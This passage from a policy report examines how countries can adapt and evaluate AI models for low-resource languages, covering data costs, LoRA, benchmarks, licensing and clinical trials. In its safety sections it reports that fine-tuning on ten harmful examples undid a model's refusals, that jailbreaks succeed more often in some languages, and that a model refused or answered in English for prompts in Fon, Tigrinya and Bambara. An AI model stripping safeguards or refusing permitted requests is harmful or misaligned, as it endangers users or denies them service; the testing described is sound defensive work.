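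The text is a bigger problem than the chips. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually breaks words in less common languages into more pieces than English words. At two and a half tokens a word, 5 billion tokens is two billion words, or 20,000 long books. Many languages have far less digital text than that. The whole Kenyan speech collection, fully transcribed, would come to perhaps 20 million words across five languages, about 1% of the two billion. A government could not easily commission the rest either. The Kenyan project paid translators 8 cents a sentence, and at that rate, with ten words a sentence, two billion words would cost $16 million.

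A country has to find text that already exists, in newspaper archives, parliamentary records, schoolbooks and radio scripts, and pay to scan it and clear the rights. If it finds only 500 million tokens, it can still train on them, perhaps more than once, but should expect a smaller improvement. The Panel's claim that adaptation with "curated local data" comes at modest cost is clearly true of the compute, but most of the expense is in curating the data.

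Larger projects are affordable too. For the third version of its SEA-LION models, AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages by training it on about 200 billion more tokens. By the same formula, that takes about 6,700 chip-hours, which cost about $13,000 at $2 an hour. Southeast Asia has hundreds of millions of internet users writing in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, but a country whose language has 300,000 speakers could not collect that much text, however much it spent.

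### Low-rank adaptation

Full training needs a lot of memory as well as time. For every parameter, the training program stores the current value, the direction of the next change and a running record of past changes. With common settings this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 gigabytes, more than a typical 80-gigabyte chip can hold.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round this. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021, and it is now the most common cheap way to adapt a large model. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and call it W. At this point in the model, a list of 4,096 numbers represents the text so far, and multiplying it by W produces a new list of the same length. Full training can alter any of the 16,777,216 numbers in W. LoRA leaves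 them all as they are and learns a correction to add on top:

W' = W + BA

A is a matrix with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, so the two can be added. A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% as many as W contains. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor. B starts out as all zeros, so when training begins W' equals W and the model behaves exactly as it did when its developer released it.

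The number 16 is the rank. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the text at this point in the model. That is plenty for learning to answer politely in a set format, but often too few for learning a language the model handles poorly. Engineers can choose a higher rank, but they then have more numbers to train.

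LoRA saves much more memory than time. The program no longer has to keep a record of changes for the frozen parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model fits comfortably on one chip. It still has to run the text through the whole model, so the arithmetic falls by only about a third. If LoRA corrects every large matrix in such a model at rank 16, the corrections come to around 40 million numbers and fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes. This is practical for a small government, because a ministry can keep one copy of the big model and a small file for each language or department.

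Marivate and colleagues trained two of their speech models in full and, in the third, only some small added layers, which follow the same idea as LoRA with a different design. After 10,000 training steps on all seven languages, the fully trained models had word error rates of 15% and 17%, while the third had 32%. This suggests that training only a small part of a model may make it less accurate, but the three models also differ in other ways.

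### Instructions, tests and release

A model that has read 5 billion tokens of local news can continue a news story, but it may not answer a question. The next step is to train it on pairs of instructions and good answers, such as a request to explain a vaccination card followed by a clear explanation. The model still predicts the next word, but training usually scores it only on the words of the answer. A few thousand carefully written pairs can make a large difference. If native speakers write 5,000 pairs at an assumed $3 each, the set costs $15,000, about 45 times the cost of computing for the training on news text.

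Many projects translate English pairs instead, because it's cheaper. The translated pairs tend to be grammatical but slightly foreign, with advice about another country's tax forms and school terms. Translation can also get critical details wrong. Pollard repeats a Gates Foundation example about a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her waters have broken. A model might translate this into English as having "thrown away water", an error that a midwife who speaks Chichewa would catch at once.

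Next the engineers test the model on material that was not used in training. For speech, this means new speakers as well as new sentences, because a model may do better on voices it was trained on. Both the Kenyan and the South African teams therefore put each speaker's recordings in either the training set or a test set, never both. If the model does well enough, the engineers shrink it to fit the available machines, test it again in case compression has made it worse, and release it to a small group of users. If these users give permission, the mistakes they find become the start of the next dataset.

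### What the South African recordings achieved

The South African project has the best published evidence on what local data can do. Marivate and colleagues began with a version of Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI. Before adaptation, its word error rate in Setswana was 223%. The rate can exceed 100% because Whisper outputs words that nobody said when it is given speech in a language it can't transcribe. After 2,000 training steps, the error rate was 13%. In Xitsonga, it fell from 190% to 12%.

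They did this on a machine with two GPUs of a type Nvidia launched in 2020. At $2 an hour each, running both for a week would cost $672. Collecting 250 hours of speech for one language, at $244 an hour, costs $61,000.

An error rate of 13% still means that about one word in eight is wrong. That is accurate enough to work out what a caller wants, but not to write down the dose of a medicine. The test recordings came from the same project as the training recordings, and most speakers were at home, where the software had checked the microphone and the noise, so someone calling from a taxi rank will get worse results.

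The team also trained Whisper on smaller parts of the collection to see how much data it needs. These are the word error rates, in per cent:

| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| isiZulu | 31.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| isiNdebele | 30.4 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Xitsonga | 24.6 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Sesotho | 24.5 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Setswana | 20.1 | 14.9 | 13.3 |
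| Tshivenda | 17.6 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

Going from 50 to 150 hours cut the error rate by about seven points on average, and the next 100 hours cut it by less than two. Each extra 100 hours costs around $24,000 at the African Next Voices price. For isiZulu, the last 100 hours cut the error rate by a fifth of a point. A government with several languages would probably do better to collect 150 hours for each before collecting 250 for any, though the error rate for Xitsonga was still falling quickly beyond 150 hours.

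The figures may overstate how much the extra data helped. The model went through each set of recordings only once, so a larger set also meant more training. Going through the smaller set several times might have produced some of the same improvement at almost no cost. If so, the case for stopping early is even stronger.

### What adaptation can damage

A model uses the same parameters for many tasks. Training it on Setswana news changes parameters that it also needs for English, arithmetic or writing code, and nothing in the new text corrects the damage, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Losing English matters even if a government only wants a Setswana service, because people mix languages. The Kenyan transcribers found frequent switching in their recordings, and a patient who speaks Dholuo may well give the name of a drug in English.

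The usual remedy is to mix some of the old kind of text into the new. If a quarter of the mixture is English, the computing cost rises by a third, which is a small increase on a bill of $330. Training with smaller steps also helps. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, so engineers can remove the correction and recover the original model.

Safety training is more fragile. Late in training, developers use relatively few examples to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can quickly undo this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

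GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a health ministry that adapts a newer one should not assume that it will still refuse the requests it refused before. The ministry can add examples of requests to refuse, written in the local language, to the training data, and run the safety tests on both the original and the adapted model. Few of the cost figures in this section include that work.

### Open release and community control

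A project has to decide who may use its data before it records anyone, because people can't properly consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. The Kenyan and South African teams both chose Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, a standard open licence that lets anyone copy the recordings, change them and sell products based on them, as long as they credit the creators.

An open licence fits the Panel's argument about reuse, because a student in Mombasa can start using the data without legal help. Marivate and colleagues point out that researchers in poorer countries find restricted datasets especially hard to obtain, so a closed licence may exclude the people the data should help.

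But the companies with the most chips and engineers can gain the most from free data, and they owe the speakers nothing beyond a credit. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data warns that AI can separate the value of data from the communities that supplied it. Data is also very hard to remove once a model has learned from it, so a community that changes its mind may be too late to withdraw it. Velasco and colleagues describe communities in post-apartheid settings that lost their land by force and now hesitate to share farming data because they see open-data projects as a threat to their autonomy.

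Both teams tried to add limits to the open licence. The South African team added a statement against voice cloning, and the Kenyan team forbids surveillance and exploitation and asks users to fill in a request form. These conditions probably have little force, since the licence allows use for any purpose and lets anyone with a copy pass it on without the form.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, sets different terms for users depending on where they are, as Marivate and colleagues explain. Suppose a start-up in Lagos and a company in California both want a collection of Igbo speech. The start-up can use it on easier terms, but has to share its improved version within the region. The company can be asked to give something back, such as money or services for the people who made the recordings. Under a related licence, Esethu, income from paying users funds more data and local jobs.

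Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that developed the speech models for te reo Māori, keeps even tighter control of its recordings, and outside developers have to ask permission to use them. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku sees itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and expects the benefits of any use to go back to the people they came from.

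Such licences also have drawbacks. Someone has to answer requests, negotiate terms and notice when a company on another continent breaks them. A developer who can't tell what a licence requires may leave the language out. There is also little experience with these licences. The Esethu dataset that Marivate and colleagues list has nine hours of speech from eight people, compared with 3,000 hours under the open licence. They chose openness for their own collection and say that the choice shows the shortcomings of standard licences.

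A government can set different rules for different kinds of data. It has little reason to restrict laws, court judgments or parliamentary records, which the public has already paid for and which contain the kind of text a language model needs most. But speakers should have a say in the terms on which their voices and family stories are used.

India is considering letting developers train AI on medical and financial records without receiving the data. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports on a draft framework, published in October, for doing this inside secure data environments. Developers would bring their model to the records and take away only the trained model. The officials who run the environment would still have to check the model before it leaves, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The approach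 would be less suitable for a speech collection, because small developers need to listen to the recordings to find out why their software keeps getting a word wrong.

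## Performance and safety gaps between languages

How much local data can help depends partly on how poorly existing systems handle a country's languages. The Panel says that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource ones. UNIN's summary of the brief gives no figures for either claim. Published tests support both, but the best models of late 2026 have nearly closed the performance gap in some languages, and the official evidence on safety comes from models more than two years old.

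### Too little text to learn from

Developers train language models largely on web text, which is scarce in most languages. FineWeb-2, a widely used public collection of web text in languages other than English, holds more than 4 billion documents, of which 605 million are in Russian. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). That is at most about 23 million documents for a continent with over 2,000 languages.

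Models tend to do better in languages with more text. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of text in 14 African languages with the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the languages in the same order. Swahili was at the top and Wolof was among the weakest. The team warns that 14 languages is a small sample. Languages with more web text probably also have more programmers and better test questions, which could explain part of the pattern.

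In Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic almost as well as in English, but it did much worse at translating into Amharic. Azime and colleagues suspect the tokeniser is the cause, because Amharic has its own script.

### What tokenisation costs

To build a tokeniser, a program starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until it has a fixed number of tokens, often 100,000 or more. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while most Amharic words are split into several. The Amharic script adds to the splitting because a computer normally needs three bytes for an Amharic character and only one for an English letter.

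Here is one sentence counted in both languages:

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The child has a fever. | ልጁ ትኩሳት አለው። |
| Words | 5 | 3 |
| Characters, including spaces | 22 | 12 |
| Bytes | 22 | 32 |
| Tokens, with a tokeniser built mainly on English | 6 | 12 to 32 |

The English sentence takes one token for each word and one for the full stop. The Amharic sentence takes 12 tokens if the tokeniser has a token for every Amharic character but nothing longer, and 32 if it has no Amharic tokens and encodes the text as bytes. A tokeniser built on plenty of Amharic could use only four. The extra tokens therefore come from the text the developer chose to build the tokeniser on, and newer tokenisers often produce fewer of them than older ones.

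Languages written in the Latin alphabet can have the same problem. In isiZulu, "I will see you" is a single word, *ngizokubona*. If the word was rare in a tokeniser's training data, the tokeniser will split it into several pieces, not necessarily where a speaker would.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* calls the result a "token tax", because companies usually charge by the token. The island chatbot described earlier would cost $27,000 a year for nine billion tokens. If the local language needed twice as many tokens for the same questions and documents, the bill would be $54,000. Replies would also take about twice as long, because a model writes one token at a time.

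A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. If an English health manual just fills the window, only half of its translation would fit in a language that needs twice as many tokens. At the worst rate in the table, less than a fifth would fit.

Adapting an open model doesn't remove the extra cost of tokenisation, because the model normally keeps its original tokeniser. Engineers can add new tokens, but must then train the model to use them. A ministry can at least estimate the cost before signing a contract by running a few hundred typical sentences through each supplier's tokeniser.

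### How large the performance gap is

AfroBench-Lite evaluates models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model of April 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, averaged 79.5 and 52.6. An African government that tested only in English would conclude that the two models were about equally good, although Gemma 3 scored 14 points lower on average in the African languages.

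The gap also depends on the task. When GPT-4.1 was asked to identify what a user wanted, such as booking a flight or checking a balance, it scored 88% in English and 84% in the African languages. In maths, it scored 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. The maths questions come from IrokoBench, an earlier set with 250 translated problems in each language. These results suggest that a ministry could let such a model direct callers to the right office long before letting it calculate their benefits.

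Some of the scores are suspect. Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model, got 11% on the English version of a multiple-choice exam on which guessing should give about 25%. The scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers. A small team can easily make the same mistake with its own tests, so it should read a sample of the answers before trusting the total.

All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026. The best recent figures come from Global-MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 42 languages on subjects from medicine to law. In February, Anthropic published five leading models' scores on this test in its technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model scored an average of 4.4 points lower in other languages than in English, and 16.2 points lower in its weakest language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gaps, at 2.7 points on average and 8.2 at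 worst. The Claude models had their largest gaps in Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali.

By November the gap was smaller again. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each newer model's score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. These are four of the 14 languages:

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
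| Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% in Swahili and 92.9% in English, so its Swahili score was 93.6% of its English score. For Sonnet 5.5, that ratio was 96.9%. If the test settings were comparable, the gap roughly halved between February and November.

The gap is clearly closing, and fastest in the most capable models. It is wider in the smaller models that a poor country is more likely to be able to afford. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of questions correctly in English, it answers about 78% correctly in Yoruba, so it gets 22 in every 100 wrong instead of 10. Anthropic ran the November tests with the models reasoning at maximum effort, which uses a lot of tokens, and a public service on a tight budget might well switch reasoning off. Sonnet 4.6 had scored about seven points higher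 at maximum effort than with reasoning off.

The November figures also leave out most of the hardest cases. Of the five languages in which the Claude models lost most in February, only Yoruba is among the 14. Global-MMLU omits thousands of languages. Azime and colleagues group Africa's languages by their readiness for safety testing and put only 58 above the lowest category, mainly because the others don't appear in FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences. In their analysis, GPT-4o often refused prompts in Fon, Tigrinya and Bambara or answered them in English.

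The Panel's first claim is therefore right about many languages and about most of the open models that governments can run cheaply. It is out of date if it means that the best commercial model does substantially worse on exam questions in Hindi, Swahili or even Yoruba than in English.

### Why translated English questions mislead

Global-MMLU is mostly a translation of an American test. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, who built it in 2024, found that 28% of the questions they examined depended on knowledge of a particular culture. Of those that required geographic knowledge, about 85% concerned North America or Europe. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, which shows that it understands written Yoruba very well. The score doesn't show whether the model knows Nigerian land law or, because the test is multiple-choice, whether it can write a clear paragraph in Yoruba.

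Translated test questions can also miss what people need to know. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test written in English for Western patients may hardly mention the disease, so translating that test into Hindi would not show whether a model gives Indian patients good advice about a persistent cough. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports that a group of civil society organisations made a broader argument to the UN that tests designed for English can miss failures in other languages, including failures of safeguards.

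Translated benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation scores partly to known faults in FLORES, so the models may be better at Yoruba than the scores suggest. Human translators make fewer such errors than machines do. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) explains that human translators produced AfriXNLI, which tests whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another. But even a perfect translation keeps the topics that the English author chose.

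One advantage of translation is that the questions are the same in both languages, which makes a lower score in the local language easier to interpret. With unrelated questions, the local test might just be harder.

One alternative is to collect questions that already exist in the language. INCLUDE collected about 197,000 from local exams in 44 languages. This method covers the right subjects at low cost, but it works only for languages in which people sit exams. The Indian set MILU also draws on regional exams. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 points lower on it in ten Indian languages than in English, though it scored slightly higher in Hindi than in English.

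Another approach is to have native speakers write everything. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) presents 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about local culture in 15 African languages, with English versions, in both text and speech. When asked open-ended questions about pictures in the African languages, open-weight models got almost none right. A model might fail such a question because it has never seen the dish in the picture or because it didn't understand the question. To distinguish these causes, *Afri-MCQA* also tested language ability separately, and the models were still much weaker in the African languages than in English.

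### Making an evaluation set with native speakers

Suppose the island wants 500 questions for testing its chatbot. Staff at the government counters already know what people ask, so the computing office can start with their notes and remove any personal details. Native speakers of different ages and districts then write each question as a resident would, including the spelling mistakes and the English words that people mix in.

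An official who knows the rules writes down what a correct answer must contain. For a question about a late pension payment, that might be the name of the form, the deadline and the office that handles appeals. A second speaker answers the question without seeing the official's notes. If the answer doesn't match the notes, the question is unclear or the notes are wrong, and the team has to fix the problem or drop the question. The team can then translate the finished questions into English, which allows a fair comparison between languages without letting an English author choose the subjects.

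The office should keep some of the questions off the internet. If a model has trained on published questions and answers, a high score shows only that it has seen them before. Native speakers should mark at least some of the answers, because an AI judge can be unreliable in their language.

Writing and checking the 500 questions would cost $5,000, assuming $10 a question. Running them through a hosted model would cost $4.50, assuming 3,000 tokens a question and $3 per million tokens. Marking the answers would take 25 hours if a person needs three minutes for each. These estimates support the Panel's view that evaluation is the cheapest step a country can take, but only where there are literate native speakers with time to do the work and officials who know the right answers.

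### How many questions are enough

A model that scores 85% on 500 questions might have scored 83% or 87% on another 500 of the same kind. Before a ministry acts on a gap between two languages, it should check that luck of this sort could not account for it. If p is the share of correct answers in one language, q the share in the other and n the number of questions in each, then the usual margin of error on the difference is

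1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

The 1.96 makes it a 95% margin, so if people repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true gap.

With 85% in English and 70% in the local language, the margin is

1.96 × √[(0.85 × 0.15)/500 + (0.70 × 0.30)/500] = 0.051

or about 5 points. The measured gap is 15 points, so the true gap is probably somewhere between 10 and 20. No sensible reading makes it zero.

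If the local score were 81%, the gap would be 4 points, with a margin of error of 4.6. The true gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the ministry could not conclude that the system was worse in the local language. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap, it would need about 1,400 questions in each language.

If the two sets contain the same questions in translation, the ministry can measure the gap more precisely with the same 500 questions. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but a hard question is usually hard in both languages. Suppose the model gets 30 questions right only in English and 10 right only in the local language, with the same result in both for the other 460. The gap is still 4 points, but a calculation based on the 40 questions with different results gives a margin of only about 2.5 points, so the gap is clear.

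If 25 of the 500 questions contain a translation mistake that makes the correct answer look wrong, they can lower the local score by up to 5 points. No formula accounts for bad questions, and adding more of the same quality will not help. For a small team, checking 500 questions properly is usually a better use of money than writing another 500.

### Safety tests in ten languages

A model trained on little text in a language may also have been trained on few examples of what to refuse in that language. Safety research has concentrated on English, and developers rely partly on the model to apply the same limits in other languages, which it does only sometimes.

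The main official evidence comes from a network of government testing bodies, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains, and now concentrates on the science of measurement. In 2025 nine of its members, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, ran a joint test in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

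The test began with 699 English prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, although some languages had only part of the set. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Speakers of each language then judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and would not help anyone planning harm.

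On average, people accepted 85.1% of the replies from one model and 73.7% from the other. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with about half the replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

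With the full set of 699 prompts, the difference between two languages has a margin of error of about 4 points, so some of the small gaps may be due to chance. The jailbreak results are too low to be explained by chance. They also go beyond the Panel's claim about low-resource languages, since Japanese and Korean have large amounts of text online.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. Vij and colleagues do not identify which model was safer. The purpose of the testing was to build a shared way of testing models, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. A Kenyan ministry that wanted the safer model would have to test both itself, though the prompts are public.

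### When the test itself goes wrong

A third AI model also judged every reply in the joint exercise, and Vij and colleagues compared its judgments with those of the human judges. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on no more than 5%. The AI judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, someone asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model being tested advised checking the law but also explained what the sample would need. The AI judge accepted this reply, but the human judge did not.

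People also had trouble judging the replies. Canada's team translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those standards, some prompts no longer described anything wrong. Most languages had only a few judges, who occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Some replies were too confused to judge. When asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model wrote a muddled passage about a film star and then drifted into English. The teams added a "not applicable" label for such replies, which can't help a criminal but would be misleading to call safe. As models become more fluent in Telugu, they will also become better at answering dangerous questions, so a good safety score from when they could barely write the language is very weak evidence of safety.

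According to the UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, most low-resource languages still cannot be systematically tested for safety, because models must first understand the language well enough for the test prompts to work.

Newer models do much better in the languages their developers check. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 requests that break the company's rules in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. At least 99% of the replies were harmless in every language, with almost no difference between languages. The requests were fairly direct, and Anthropic ran its harder versions only in English. None of the seven is a low-resource language. The official test includes two such languages, Swahili and Telugu, but uses old models. The evidence therefore supports little more than the Panel's wording, that protections are weaker in *some*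 low-resource languages.

### What local testing can guarantee

If a supplier advertises a score of 85% and native speakers measure 70%, the ministry has the grounds for negotiation that the Panel describes. But its bargaining power depends on having another product to choose, and a supplier with a few thousand users in a language may decide that closing the gap isn't worth the expense.

A test that finds no failures is less conclusive. If a system handles 300 dangerous requests without a bad reply, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. The island's chatbot receives three million questions a year. If one in a thousand is dangerous, a 1% failure rate would mean 30 bad replies a year. This estimate also assumes that real requests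 resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a system will try things its testers never thought of.

Any result also applies only to the version and settings the ministry tested, so staff need to rerun the questions after every change.

Neighbouring countries can share some of this work, as the Panel recommends. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili questions to check whether a model understands everyday speech, but they would need separate answers to questions about pensions or land, and perhaps separate judges of what is acceptable.

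A country can take part in a shared test without controlling it. In the joint exercises, Kenya's institute translated prompts, judged replies in Swahili and later designed tasks on fraud. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Kenya's institute doing so. Kenya may well be able to run such tests itself, but the documents don't settle the question. If it can't, it has to wait for a partner to run them whenever a supplier changes a model that Kenyans already use.

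## Measured benefits in health, farming and the wider economy

A high score on a test set doesn't show that a system improves patients' health or makes farmers better off. UNIN's and Xinhua's accounts of the brief don't name the studies behind its claim of documented benefits in health and agriculture or its doubts about economy-wide gains from frontier models. The Panel made a similar claim about narrow systems in July, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives references for it, though some don't closely match the claim. For example, the report says task-specific AI is delivering early disease screening in "resource-limited settings", but the screening trial it cites took place in Sweden.

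There is better evidence from poorer countries, though far more of it concerns accuracy than health or income.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Worldwide, 30% to 40% of people with tuberculosis have no diagnosis, according to *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*. An X-ray can often show the disease before symptoms start, but many clinics have nobody who can read one. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software as an alternative to a human reader. The software gives each image a score, for example from 0 to 100 (Min, Halton and colleagues, *Scanned*, 2025). The clinic sends everyone above a chosen score for a laboratory test. The WHO wants the software to flag at least 90% of people who have tuberculosis (its sensitivity) and to clear at least 70% of people who don't (its specificity).

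One of the largest field studies comes from Yichang, a city in central China. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* covers 93,319 patients at 39 county and township facilities between 2022 and 2024. Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of them. The radiologists' original reports identified 70 of these cases, or 26%. When the researchers later ran the same images through the program JF CXR-1, it flagged 229, or 84%.

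The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. The radiologists were writing routine reports and may not have been thinking about tuberculosis, while the program looks for it in every image. The study also could not include patients whose tuberculosis was never confirmed. The researchers ran the program after the fact, so no patient got treatment sooner because of it.

False alarms matter too when only three patients in a thousand have the disease. A program that only just met the WHO's specificity target would wrongly flag about 27,900 of the 93,046 patients without confirmed tuberculosis, or 122 for every true case it found. A specificity of 95% would still produce 20 false alarms for every true case. Each one needs a laboratory test, so a clinic with a small laboratory may not be able to test every patient the software flags.

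In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, health workers took X-ray vans into communities to look for tuberculosis in people who had not come to a clinic. Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* that the AI software used to detect the disease on X-rays exceeded the WHO's minimum targets. They also compared the programme with five districts that used conventional screening. This comparison is closer to a test of real benefit, but districts can differ in how common tuberculosis is and how hard staff look for it.

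Some of that team work for DeepTek, a medical imaging company. Such ties are common in this field. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* (Vijayan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), an account of experience in low- and middle-income countries, was written by six employees of Qure.ai, which sells one of the leading programs.

The most useful evidence on patients is a randomised trial in Malawi, which Peter MacPherson and colleagues published in 2021. They assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, to an HIV test, or to an HIV test plus a computer-read X-ray, with a sputum test for anyone with a high X-ray score. Within eight weeks, 5 people in usual care and 15 in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment. Among those treated, the typical wait was 11 days in usual care and 1 day in the X-ray group.

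These numbers are small, and the benefit came from the whole package of tests. The package cost about $20 extra per person, and the team judged it very unlikely to be good value by their standard. They found less tuberculosis than expected, and screening costs more per case found where the disease is rarer. The trial was also too short and too small to show whether screening saved lives. "Documented benefits" is fair if it means finding more cases and treating them sooner, but the evidence for fewer deaths is much weaker.

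### A general model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and works without a doctor in the room. Penda's AI Consult tool checks the officer's work during the visit. When the officer finishes part of the electronic record, the tool sends the text to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines. The reply takes about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open. A red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

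In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

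The doctors judged the officers' notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could make the same care look better. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had these answers for only 39% of visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

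In a second, more rigorous trial from April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 officers, who saw 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

Adjusting for the clinic and the officer moved the estimate in the tool's favour. The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The adjustment mattered because the balance between the two groups differed greatly from clinic to clinic. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. In Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. A simple comparison of the two totals can mislead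 if patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse whoever treats them.

Agweyu and colleagues put the result at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The trial had fewer than 200 failures, which left little to compare. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

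The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs and the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

One reason may be that officers left much of the advice unused. Doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed only 195 in full. In the earlier study, Penda had raised use of the tool by coaching staff and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The trial added no such incentives, so it better reflects ordinary use but may understate what the tool could achieve.

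The trial could also have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool prompted her to double-check an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She heard a heart murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child like that might not have become noticeably worse in that time. But one case can't show how often the tool helps in this way, or how often its warnings lead officers to refer healthy children to specialists.

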